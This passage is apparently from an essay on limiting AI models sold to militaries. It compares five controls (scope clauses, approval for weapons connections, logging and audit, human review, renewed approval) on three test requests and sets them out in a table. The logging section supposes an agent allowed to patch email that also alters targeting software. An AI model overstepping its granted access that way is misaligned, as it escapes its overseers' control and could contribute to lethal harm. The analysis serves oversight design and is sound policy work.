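A company that knows it is supplying an army has other ways to limit what its model does. Some work better than others for the three test requests closest to the fighting: the fighter maintenance schedule, the ammunition routes and the shared network.

A *scope clause* in the contract lists the work that the model may do. It works well for aircraft maintenance, because scheduling inspections and repairs is easy to distinguish from choosing aircraft for a raid. It can also divide the ammunition work by allowing shipments between depots and excluding deliveries to guns in action. It is of little use for the shared network, because the same patch protects both the payroll and the targeting program.

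*Approval for connections to weapons functions* suits the network much better. The model could patch the mail and payroll servers without approval, but someone outside the administrator's unit would have to agree before it received a password for the targeting program. If both ran on one server, the approver would have to decide about the whole machine. The aircraft schedule would need approval only if it fed directly into software that assigns strikes. The ammunition routes would mostly fall outside this control because they don't connect to a weapons system.

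*Logging and audit* means keeping a record of what the model did and having someone independent read it. On the network, a log can show whether an agent that had permission to patch email also changed the targeting software. For ammunition, it can show a pattern that no single request reveals, such as weeks of deliveries to a battery that is shelling a town. An audit can find misuse only after it has happened, and the company often can't read the logs itself. Anthropic, for example, can't see the Pentagon's prompts. That leaves military inspectors and legislators, but Toh and Ayoub warn that even basic facts about the Pentagon's AI are often hidden from Congress, so it could easily turn out that nobody independent reads the log.

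*Human review* requires a qualified person to approve the output before anyone acts on it. It is a good safeguard for aircraft, because a mechanic can spot a missed inspection that might kill a pilot. An officer can also check that an ammunition route doesn't run through a refugee camp. But review doesn't catch bad purposes, and reviewers get tired. One officer who approved Maven's detections described the process to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

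Under *renewed approval*, the army has to ask again when the use changes, which is the most direct answer to drift. Moving Claude from document searches to strike planning would have required a new decision if the contract had counted it as a change. The trigger has to be recognisable, such as a new data source or a new connection to a weapon. For the network, installing targeting software on a server that had run only email would count. A maintenance contract could require a new decision if the air base went from peacetime training to bombing, and an ammunition contract could require one if the supply unit moved from exercises to war. The approval would have to come before the operation.

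| Control | Fighter maintenance | Ammunition routes | Shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope clause | Handles it well | Separates depot shipments from supply to guns in action | Handles it poorly |
| Approval for weapons connections | Needed only if the schedule feeds strike planning | Mostly misses it | Handles it best |
| Logging and audit | Some use | Shows patterns after the event | Shows which systems the model changed |
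| Human review | Catches dangerous mistakes | Checks the route and destination | Catches faulty changes |
| Renewed approval | Applies when training turns into combat | Applies when exercises turn into war | Applies when new software arrives |

For the maintenance schedule, a scope clause and a mechanic's signature would probably be enough. The network needs a log and control over connections. The ammunition routes are the hardest case because the request is for help delivering ammunition to the guns, and checking can't make that remote from the violence. A company has to decide in the contract whether it will support that army's fighting.

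All five controls work only if the customer is known and mostly keeps its word. Even with them in place, the company should decline a contract with an army that is committing atrocities. The controls also don't cover undeclared accounts that identity checks miss. For those accounts, training the model to refuse a narrow set of requests is still useful if the conversation itself reveals the wrongdoing.
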